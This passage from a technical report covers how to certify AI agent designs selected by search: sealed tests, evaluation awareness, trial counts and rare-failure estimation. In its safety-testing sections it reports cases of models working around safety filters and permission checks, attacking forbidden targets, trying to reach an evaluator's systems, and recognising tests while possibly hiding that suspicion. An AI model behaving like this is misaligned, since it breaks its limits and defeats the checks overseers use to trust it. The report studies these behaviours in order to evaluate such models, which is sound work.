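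Shin used this arrangement to look for better ways of combining 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The search used data up to the end of 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the search had ended, then scored the winning methods on them once. The agent could not have opened the test data early because they were not in its workspace.

Three separate searches made 661 attempts. Compared with a simple average of the forecasts, the three winners had errors that were 14%, 49% and 19% smaller on the search data. On the later data, the first two were still better, by 5% and 19%, but the third was 9% worse. (With only 36 quarters of later data, none of these differences is statistically significant.)

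Shin points out two gaps in the arrangement. The language model may have learned about the years after 2016 in training, so data that are new to the workspace may not be new to the model. Written instructions also don't restrict an agent as reliably as a locked file does. Shin told the agent not to combine the method under study with others, but as improvements became harder to find, all three searches drifted beyond the original task, and the log showed the drift without stopping it.

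The company could copy most of this by locking the scoring program, logging every design that anyone scored, and having someone write the test tasks after it had frozen the winning design. Without the log, an outsider could not check that the test stayed sealed.

The test material must be protected from the chosen agent as well as from the engineers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. Evaluators should therefore keep the answers, the scoring program and the records of other runs out of the agent's reach.

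### Resemblance between the test and real use

A good result on a sealed test supports a conclusion only about the kind of situation the trials came from. The company can make its trials new in several ways, and each supports a different claim.

| What is new | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Items of the same kind | The winner is good at this kind of task, not just at the items used in the search | Every other kind of task |
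| Kinds of task | Its good behaviour extends to work that the search did not cover | Other tools, permissions and users |
| Environments | Its good behaviour does not depend on one test set-up | Situations that nobody thought to build |
| Limited real deployment | Its failure rate is low for these users and tasks, at this time | Wider use, later use and rare emergencies |

To certify a failure rate in use, the company needs trials that cover situations in roughly the proportions in which they occur in use. It can check this by comparing the trials' mix of tasks, tools and run lengths with records of real use. Unfamiliar tasks and environments are good for finding failures, but testers usually pick them because they are hard, so the company should report those trials separately. OpenAI, for example, builds many of its tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error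 rates are not typical of real traffic.

Replaying past work is one way to get close to real use. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra produce a new one, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 runs by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%).

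OpenAI also measured how realistic the simulation was. It showed a judge model the original run and Astra's simulated run and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

The replay has limits. OpenAI points out that its staff's use differs from use outside the company. The replay also misses any problems Astra would have caused before the last turn, because earlier models produced that part of each conversation. And a flag from an AI monitor is not strictly a real outcome, because the monitor can be wrong.

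A limited real deployment lets the company test its design without a simulation, and it can reveal behaviour too rare for a test of ordinary size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of Mythos 5.1's internal use found cases in which the model had worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. At that rate, the company's 3,000 trials would most likely have missed such behaviour if each trial produced one response. But failures in deployment do real harm, so the company would have to start with tasks on which a failure would do little harm, and those may not resemble the tasks it worries about most.

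### Models that recognise a test

Even a sealed and realistic test can mislead if the design recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognize tests when asked. Twelve models judged 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one random record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test record as more test-like 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

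These figures depend on the choice of records. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real-use records came from which model had produced the record, although this should not affect the ratings. Also, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

Other researchers therefore count how often models bring up the subject unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated work at an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose findings OpenAI published, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI counted mentions of the subject in its replayed coding tasks.

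| Test | Model | Runs that mention testing |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, simulated safety research | Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% without reasoning, 17.1% with |
| Souly and colleagues, simulated safety research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% without reasoning, 36.3% with |
| OpenAI, replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI, replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
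| Apollo Research, deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% at high effort, 50.6% at maximum |

Astra mentioned testing at least four times as often in Apollo's scenarios as in ordinary coding tasks. Recognition of testing thus seems most common in tests for rare and serious misbehaviour, where a company has the least other evidence.

How often a model says it suspects a test is only a lower bound on how often it does, since it may recognise a test and not mention it. OpenAI warns that as training continues, models may stop showing their thoughts about grading and oversight in their written reasoning. Measurements of a model's internal activity can detect some of this unstated suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of suspicion of about 29% by this method.

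Evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is weaker. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far. When Anthropic suppressed such signals in Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. In OpenAI's replay, Astra's advantage over its predecessor stayed about the same when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned testing.

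A model that believes nothing is real may also misbehave in a test in ways it would not in real use. So a company cannot simply assume that its test is too lenient and subtract a margin.

### Why more trials do not help

Suppose the winner would fail 9.1% of the time in use, but recognises 80% of the trials as tests and fails only 1% of those. Its expected failure rate in the test is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 9.1% = 2.6%

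In 3,000 trials the company would see about 79 failures, give or take 9, and the design would easily meet a 5% limit. In 30,000 trials it would see about 786, give or take 28. Both tests would estimate the wrong failure rate, 2.6%, though the larger one would estimate it more precisely.

Selection makes this worse. If two designs both fail 9.1% of the time in use but only one recognises tests, that one looks more than three times as safe when the company ranks designs by test behaviour. A handful of such designs among 1,000 could fill the top of the ranking. A predictor trained on earlier designs' test results would have the same weakness. Sample splitting doesn't help, because the winner has the same advantage in the sealed trials as in the search.

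Training can also encourage models to recognize tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of tests in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. That doesn't prove that training rewarded the awareness, since a more capable model might notice more tests anyway. Bengio and colleagues plan to avoid one form of this pressure on their predictor by never letting the results of deploying one version influence the choice of the next. This would not remove the pressure on the agents that the predictor ranked.

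### More realistic tests, internal measurements and staged release

Testers can make the test harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues did so by imitating a real coding assistant in detail, including its tools and its way of handling long conversations. On ordinary tasks, the models they tested could barely distinguish the imitation from the institute's real use of the assistant, and the best model was right 62% of the time. But all the models judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like than real use.

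A more realistic simulation may not solve that, because the tasks themselves arouse suspicion. An agent rarely gets a real chance to sabotage safety research, so it has good reason to doubt that an apparent chance is real. Souly and colleagues reply that this matters less if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, since the agent would then behave the same way there as in the test. That seems right for suspicion caused by the task, but it doesn't apply to suspicion caused by flaws in the simulation, because real use wouldn't have those flaws.

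Rejecting models that voice suspicion of being tested may also select for models that are suspicious but don't say so. In the tool that Souly and colleagues used, the AI model running the test can go back and try again when the tested model voices suspicion. They acknowledge that this might select for conversations in which the suspicion is hidden, though they expect the effect to be small for now. A company that discarded every design that talked about being tested would run the same risk on a larger scale.

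Another option is to discard the trials that the winner recognised as tests. OpenAI suggests treating them much like test items that the model saw in training. Sometimes too few trials remain. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic also expected the model to be aware of this even when it did not say so (quoted in Willison, 2025). The remaining trials are also not a random sample, since they probably include fewer extreme situations.

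Internal measurements can detect recognition that the model does not put into words, and they let researchers suppress it and observe what changes. However, they require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. Suppression may also alter more than the recognition, so a change in behaviour does not prove that recognition was the cause.

In a staged release, the company gives the chosen design to a few users and widens access step by step. This provides the freshest evidence, since there is no test to recognise, but the situations that matter may never arise. Months of use without incident would not rule out a model inclined to sabotage, which, as Souly and colleagues note, might act only when it was confident of not being caught, or might wait for some other trigger.

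### Who should hold the test

Developers know their own systems best, can test them most cheaply, and still do most of the testing. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. But the people who built the chosen design want it to pass, and the test has to be kept from them. A separate team in the same company can keep the test hidden if the builders have no access to its files or results, but that team still answers to managers who want to release the product.

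An outside evaluator is more independent, and some already run tests on which developers compete. The ARC Prize Foundation, for instance, runs ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Astra nearly matched human performance on that test. The company could sensibly let the outsider write the tasks, hold them, and judge the results, with both sides agreeing on the scoring rule and pass mark in advance.

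Independent testing is of limited use without enough time and access. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. Apollo tested a near-final version, so its results apply to the released model only to the extent that the last changes didn't affect the behaviour it tested. It saw little misbehaviour but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised that it was being evaluated.

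UK AISI's independent testing of the same model found behaviour that OpenAI's own test had not shown. OpenAI had given Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and placed an easier, off-limits target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. UK AISI then built a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on accidentally. Astra attacked simulated software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules explicitly excluded the internet, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour.

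## Stating the claim and sizing the test

The number of fresh trials a company needs depends on what it wants to claim. It might claim that the winner fails less than 1% of the time, or that the winner fails less often than the agent it would replace. It might also claim that its method of searching among 1,000 designs and deploying the winner gives good results on average.

Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. A winner that halves the old agent's failure rate from 12% to 6% still breaks a 5% limit. Or suppose nine out of ten runs of a search return a design that fails 1% of the time, and the tenth returns one that fails 30% of the time. The average failure rate is 3.9%, but a company that deploys the tenth design has an agent that fails 30% of the time. A company deciding whether to release a particular agent needs a claim about that agent. The claim about the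 method matters more to people who will run the search repeatedly, or who want to know whether it is worth running.

### Claims about the search procedure

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, set out to estimate how well a search procedure does on average. They define this as

θ(B) = average score, on a new task, of the configuration that a search with budget B returns

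The average covers new tasks, new samples of development tasks and the search's own randomness. Estimating it directly would mean running the whole search many times. The paper's method, SIREN, starts from one finished search and its shortlist of candidates. It randomly splits a pool of tasks that the search never used into two halves. It uses scores on one half to weight the candidates, giving better ones more weight, and scores on the other half to measure the weighted average. SIREN repeats this over ten random splits and averages the results. Its margin of error accounts for each task's effect on both the weights and the measurement.

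Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using 11 open models, two search tools and four budgets, for 176 cases in total. In each case they asked whether the tuned system beat the untuned default. The winner's own score on the pool gave the right answer in 109 cases, and SIREN gave it in 167. For example, Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics by default, and the winner of one search scored 21.4%, so tuning seemed to help. SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which matched the reference value and meant that tuning had slightly hurt performance.

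However, much of this contrast comes from a difference in what gets deployed. The reference value is for a rule that picks a candidate from the shortlist at random, using SIREN's weights. Those weights are nearly equal, because each is proportional to e raised to the candidate's score, and scores lie between 0 and 1. A candidate that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and a company that deploys its best candidate would usually do better. When Zhang and colleagues judged each method against its own deployment rule, the winner's score and SIREN both gave the right answer in 165 of the 176 cases, with average errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points. This comparison probably still understates the error in the winner's score, because it treats the candidates' scores on the pool, including any luck, as their true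 quality.

In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 tasks, luck made the winner's score 4.3 points too high on average, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval around that score contained the true value only 49% of the time.

SIREN's guarantees apply to one finished search and its shortlist, not to what a new search would return. Zhang and colleagues compared the two by rerunning one search on five new development samples. The difference was about half a point, with a margin of error of more than two points either way, so they could not call the two equivalent. A company could use SIREN to learn whether tuning is worthwhile, but to certify its winner, it should freeze that design and test it alone.

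### How many clean trials a limit requires

Suppose the company wants to show that the winner's failure rate is below a limit p, and will pass it only if it gets through n trials without a failure. If the true rate is exactly p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse design has a smaller chance. To keep the chance of a false pass at or below α, the company needs

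(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials at 95% confidence (α = 0.05) | Clean trials at 99% confidence (α = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence the answer is always close to 3/p, so a limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many trials. The company's 3,000 trials are just enough to certify a rate below 0.1%, provided that not one of them fails. Because the trials are fresh, the number of designs in the search does not appear in the formula. (Several finalists sharing one test would need a stricter pass mark.)

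The 95% confidence level means that a design whose failure rate is at or above the limit passes at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a passing design is 95% likely to be good, because that also depends on how often the search produces good designs. Suppose one search in 20 returns a design that fails 0.1% of the time, and the other 19 return designs that fail 1% of the time, which is the limit. The 299-trial test passes the good design 74% of the time and each bad one 5% of the time. Because bad designs are so much more common, they make up 56% of the designs that pass.

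### The cost in good designs rejected

A zero-failure test needs relatively few trials, but it rejects many designs that meet the limit. A design with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a design would need a failure rate of about 0.075%, roughly one-thirteenth of the limit.

Allowing some failures makes the test fairer to good designs, at the price of more trials. If the company allows one failure, a design at the limit can pass in two ways, with no failures or with exactly one, so the condition becomes

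(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

For a 1% limit and α = 0.05, this takes 473 trials. The same reasoning gives a plan for any number of allowed failures:

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing, true rate 0.5% | Chance of passing, true rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | over 99% |

The power of the test is the chance that a good design passes. All four plans cap the chance of a false pass at 5% and differ only in power. If the company expects its winner's rate to be far below the limit, 473 trials would be enough. If it expects a rate of around 0.5%, it should probably use all 3,000.

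Like the pass mark, the number of trials has to stay fixed once testing begins. Suppose the company plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and then runs another 174 to use the 473-trial plan instead. A design at the limit can now pass in two ways, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

The pass mark must also be well below the number of failures that a design exactly at the limit would produce on average. With a 5% limit and 3,000 trials, that average is 150. A pass mark of 150 would let through about half of all designs at the limit. To keep false passes to 5%, the company has to set the mark at 130. A design with a true failure rate of 4% would then pass about 84% of the time, and one with a rate of 4.5% about 35% of the time.

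### Testing for an improvement

To show that the winner is better than the existing agent, the company should run both on the same tasks. For each task it records 1 if only the old agent failed, −1 if only the new one failed, and 0 if the two had the same outcome. The average of these numbers is the reduction in the failure rate. Its standard error is

√(v/n)

where n is the number of tasks and v is the variance of the recorded numbers, roughly the share of tasks on which the two agents had different outcomes. With v = 0.1 and 64 tasks, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a measured improvement of 4 points could easily be luck. Hu and Tang's final checks on 64 items had a typical error of 5.7 points, which corresponds to a v of about 0.2.

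Pairing helps because some tasks are hard for both agents and some are easy for both. If each agent failed on 10% of tasks independently of the other, v would be 0.18. The more their failures coincide, the lower v gets and the fewer tasks the company needs.

Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance of declaring an improvement when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of size δ. Then δ must be about 2.5 standard errors (1.64 for the 5% limit and 0.84 for the 80% chance), which gives n ≈ 6.2 × v/δ². With v = 0.1, detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 250 tasks, a 2-point improvement about 1,550, and a 1-point improvement about 6,200. Each task takes two trials, one per agent, so 3,000 trials cover 1,500 tasks, enough to detect an improvement of about 2 points.

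In the running example, the winner's true failure rate is 9.1%, which is 2.9 points lower than the average candidate's. If the existing agent failed as often as the average candidate, about 740 tasks would be enough to show the improvement. Against a 5% limit, the same winner could get only a false pass, however many trials were run.

### Trials that repeat one another

All these calculations assume independent trials, and test suites for AI agents often break that assumption. Engineers commonly write a few templates, such as "a customer demands a refund for X", and fill each one in many ways. An agent that handles one version badly is likely to handle the others badly too. If each template produces m trials and the outcomes within a template have correlation ρ, then n trials carry about as much information as

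n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 trials from 30 templates, m is 10. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, and the 300 trials are worth about 55. A clean result would then support a limit of about 5%, not 1%.

Running the same templates more times hardly helps. With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of trials from 30 templates would be worth no more than 60 independent ones. The company's 3,000 trials would be worth 59 if they came from 30 templates, 545 if they came from 300, and the full 3,000 if each had its own template. When writing a new template costs more than running another trial, the company will be tempted to write too few templates.

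Rewording a question can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model rewrite 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. They then estimated how likely several small open models were to give a harmful answer to each version. For a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion with one wording and 1.5 in a thousand with another. Thousands of runs on the first wording without a harmful answer would have given almost no information about the second.

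A test with no failures cannot show how strongly failures cluster, so the company would have to estimate ρ from earlier designs or from the search. Failures can also cluster in time, for instance when one mistake leaves an agent in a bad state for its next task. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this with two unknowns: the chance that a run fails, and the chance that it fails if the previous run failed. Resetting the agent and its environment between trials removes this dependence, but it makes the trials less like real use if the agent keeps its memory between tasks in deployment.

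### Failure rates too low to test

An agent known for certain to fail less than 0.1% of the time could still fail up to 1,000 times in a million uses. For serious harms, the company may want a limit of one failure in a million uses, which takes about three million trials without a failure to establish, or one in a billion, which takes about three billion.

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system exactly at that limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

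They also examine two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that failures are independent at very low rates would take as much testing as the voting was meant to avoid.

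Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and that people can test much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.32 years. AI agents may be closer to this exception than flight software, because a company can run thousands of simulated copies at once. The company would still have to judge every outcome correctly, and the simulation would have to be realistic enough to include the situations that cause one failure in a million.

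Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a long clean record says about the future. They assumed that the observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, the company should expect a 50% chance of another 3,000, a 9% chance of another 30,000 and a 0.3% chance of another million. To expect much better odds, it needs some other reason to believe that the design is safe.

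### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such a reason with test results. It starts from a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it after the trials. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new agent. An expert might at most defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below 0.01%." *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early study of how to reason from such a claim.

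The approach that grew out of such work is conservative Bayesian inference. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains for self-driving cars, it considers every prior that agrees with the expert's statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Suppose the expert has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most g, the company wants to show that it is at most p, and p is larger than g. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at g. It puts the rest just above p, where a design breaks the limit but is as likely as possible to survive the test. After n clean trials, the probability that the design meets the limit is at least

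θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a limit of 0.1% and a g of 0.01%, an expert who starts 90% sure needs 830 clean trials to become 95% sure, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule. An expert who starts 50% sure needs 3,270, and one who starts 10% sure needs 5,710. The less confident experts need more than 2,995 because they want a stronger conclusion, a 95% probability that this design meets the limit. The zero-failure rule only limits how often bad designs pass. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could make testing self-driving cars feasible if confidence in them is already fairly high.

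So the conclusion depends on where the 90% comes from. The record of earlier winners from the same search would be a better source than the new winner's score, which can't be used because selection has inflated it. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this too. If all of n earlier products met the requirement, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that the next one does is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten give 92%. But to count an earlier winner as a success, the company must know that it failed less than 0.01% of the time, which takes about 30,000 clean trials or a lot of real use for each. The new winner must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

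A staged release can supply some of the missing evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". Conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the chance of completing the next stage without a failure, and the bound rises as safe operation continues. The method is poorly suited to harms so severe that even one would be unacceptable.

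### Extrapolating to rare behaviours of language models

Recent methods try to learn about rare failures from more than a count of passes and fails. A model may answer a dangerous question safely 999 times and harmfully once, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures, for each question, the probability q that the model shows the harmful behaviour. It converts each q to a score, −ln(−ln q), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that reach it. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest q among many more questions than were tested.

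In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts covered up to 90,000 questions. Forecasts based on 900 questions came within a factor of ten of the true worst probability 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts came that close 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that the most extreme questions follow the same straight line (a Gumbel tail), and that the questions in use come from the same source as those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model would break the second assumption. The forecasts also come without margins of error, so they can't certify a design, though a high forecast is a good reason to reject one.

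Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given question, which can be far from obvious. When they took one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. To avoid sampling so much, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer:

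weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

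This method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful answers. It also assumes that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never produces, the samples will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. This is a particular worry after a search, which tends to leave designs whose remaining failures nobody thought to look for. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason before replying. They describe how to extend the method to longer conversations, but have not yet shown that it works there.

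Other methods approach a rare failure in steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, and a modest sample can measure each step. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need an unsafe version. The method pauses at intervals and shifts sampling towards the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure.

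Both methods depend on a guide to which cases are getting close to failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which focuses on models that act as agents, explains why testers can't get a perfect guide. The ideal guide would be the exact probability that a run will end in failure, given what has happened so far. Before the run begins, that probability is the number the tester wants to know. Training a model to predict it is also hard, because a failure with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million ordinary runs. Testers must therefore use imperfect guides, and with a limited number of runs they can miss failures that give no early sign.

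## Dividing a budget between search and testing

If the company freezes one winner and tests it once on fresh evidence, the chance of a false pass does not depend on how many designs it searched. A test that passes at most 5% of unsafe designs does so whether the winner came from ten candidates or a million. In this sense, 3,000 real trials can support a search of any size. Searching starts to use up trials when the company compares designs on some of them, or tests several finalists and keeps one that passes.

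When the trials begin, the chosen design has a fixed true failure rate. A bad search may have made an unsafe choice more likely, but the outcomes of fresh trials depend only on the design and the tasks. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, show that this holds for any selection rule, even "an ad-hoc, adaptive exploratory data analysis". The company doesn't have to explain how it chose the design, as long as the choice did not use the test data.

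The guarantee from a fresh test also holds separately for each design that might have won, which isn't true of some other methods. Neufeld and colleagues simulated contests in which one candidate was better than all the others, which were equally good. They drew 90% confidence intervals around the winning scores and widened them to allow for the number of candidates. Over all the contests, the intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time, but when the wrong candidate won, they contained it only 81% of the time.

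### Testing several finalists

Suppose the company tests ten finalists and will deploy any that passes. If all ten are at the limit and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Lowering the error rate of each test doesn't help if the number of tests grows in proportion. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives an example in which 50 independent tests, each with a 1% error rate, have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one false result.

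The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error, α, equally among the finalists. With m finalists, each must pass a test whose false-pass rate is α/m. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the overall chance of a false pass is at most m × α/m = α. This holds even if the results are correlated, for instance because all the finalists face the same tasks.

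Putting α/m into the zero-failure rule gives the number of clean trials that each finalist needs:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α/m, so n ≈ ln(m/α) / p

For a 1% limit and an overall false-pass rate of 5%, the exact numbers are:

| Finalists tested | Clean trials for each | Trials in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 | 5,280 |
| 100 | 757 | 75,700 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 986,000 |

As finalists are added, the number of trials per finalist grows slowly, but the total grows quickly because each trial runs only one design. This is less of a problem when the same data can be used to evaluate every candidate. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) compares 1,000 solutions to a planning problem on the same million random scenarios, where checking a solution takes only some arithmetic. In *StepCOPS* (2026), which selects among language-model policies, a useful guarantee about the worst 10%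 of outcomes takes roughly 248 recorded runs for 20 candidates and 427 for 500, which is 72% more data for 25 times as many candidates. The company can't share data between designs this way in its real trials, but it might be able to in a simulator during the search.

The count m must include every finalist the company would have tested if an earlier one had failed. If the company plans to test the runner-up only if the favourite fails, m = 2 even if the favourite passes.

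The number of trials needed also depends on the statistical method. Farzaneh and Simeone introduce the subject with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that works for any loss between 0 and 1. For a single finalist and a 1% limit, it would require 14,979 clean trials instead of 299. They point out that exact binomial calculations are more powerful when each outcome is a pass or a fail, and the table uses those calculations.

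### Spending 3,000 trials

The company could use 2,000 trials to compare twenty finalists, with 100 trials each, and save 1,000 to test the best one. If it has no failures in the test, the result supports an upper limit of 0.30% on its failure rate at 95% confidence. Choosing among twenty finalists doesn't weaken this result, because the comparison used separate trials. Alternatively, the company could give three finalists 1,000 trials each and keep one that has no failures. Each finalist must then be tested at the stricter level of α/3, so a result with no failures supports the weaker limit of 0.41%.

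A good plan must also have a reasonable chance of passing a safe design. Suppose that one finalist in three fails 0.05% of the time, the others fail 1% of the time, and the predictor cannot tell them apart. (These designs are far safer than the earlier winner, which failed 9.1% of the time and would fail any of these tests.) The plans compare as follows:

| Trials for comparing finalists | Trials for the final test | Failures allowed | Limit | Chance that a design passes |
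|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 on one | 3 | 0.30% | 31% |
| 4 finalists × 150 | 2,400 on the best | 2 | 0.30% | 55% |
| 4 finalists × 250 | 2,000 on the best | 1 | 0.30% | 53% |
| 4 finalists × 500 | 1,000 on the best | 0 | 0.30% | 48% |
| 20 finalists × 100 | 1,000 on the best | 0 | 0.30% | 34% |
| None | 1,000 on each of 3 | 0 each | 0.41% | 49% |

If the company picks a single finalist, there is a two-in-three chance that the design is bad and shouldn't pass, however much the company tests it. Comparing four finalists first is clearly better. Comparing twenty helps much less, because a design that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. Many bad finalists therefore tie with the good ones, and adding more finalists does not break the ties.

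Testing three finalists in parallel looks competitive because its limit is looser, at 0.41%. With the same limit, the plan that compares four finalists on 250 trials each and then runs 2,000 trials on the best would succeed 71% of the time.

The same thing happens at higher failure rates. With the earlier numbers, the predictor's first choice has an average true failure rate of 9.1%. If the company runs 100 trials on each of the predictor's top twenty designs and picks the one with the fewest failures, the average is about 8.9%. If it runs 500 trials on each of the top four instead, the average is about 8.5%. The company would do better to test fewer finalists more thoroughly because their true rates have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, while a rate measured in 100 trials has a standard error of about 3 points.

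Published procedures also tend to save most of the data for the test. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) studied how to choose a cutoff score that decides who receives a treatment, such as an advertisement or a form of job counselling. They used 20% of the data to pick promising cutoffs and 80% to test them against the existing policy. In simulations where no cutoff could beat the existing policy, adopting the cutoff with the best estimate was a mistake more than 80% of the time. The procedures that tested cutoffs before adopting them kept their error rate below the chosen level.

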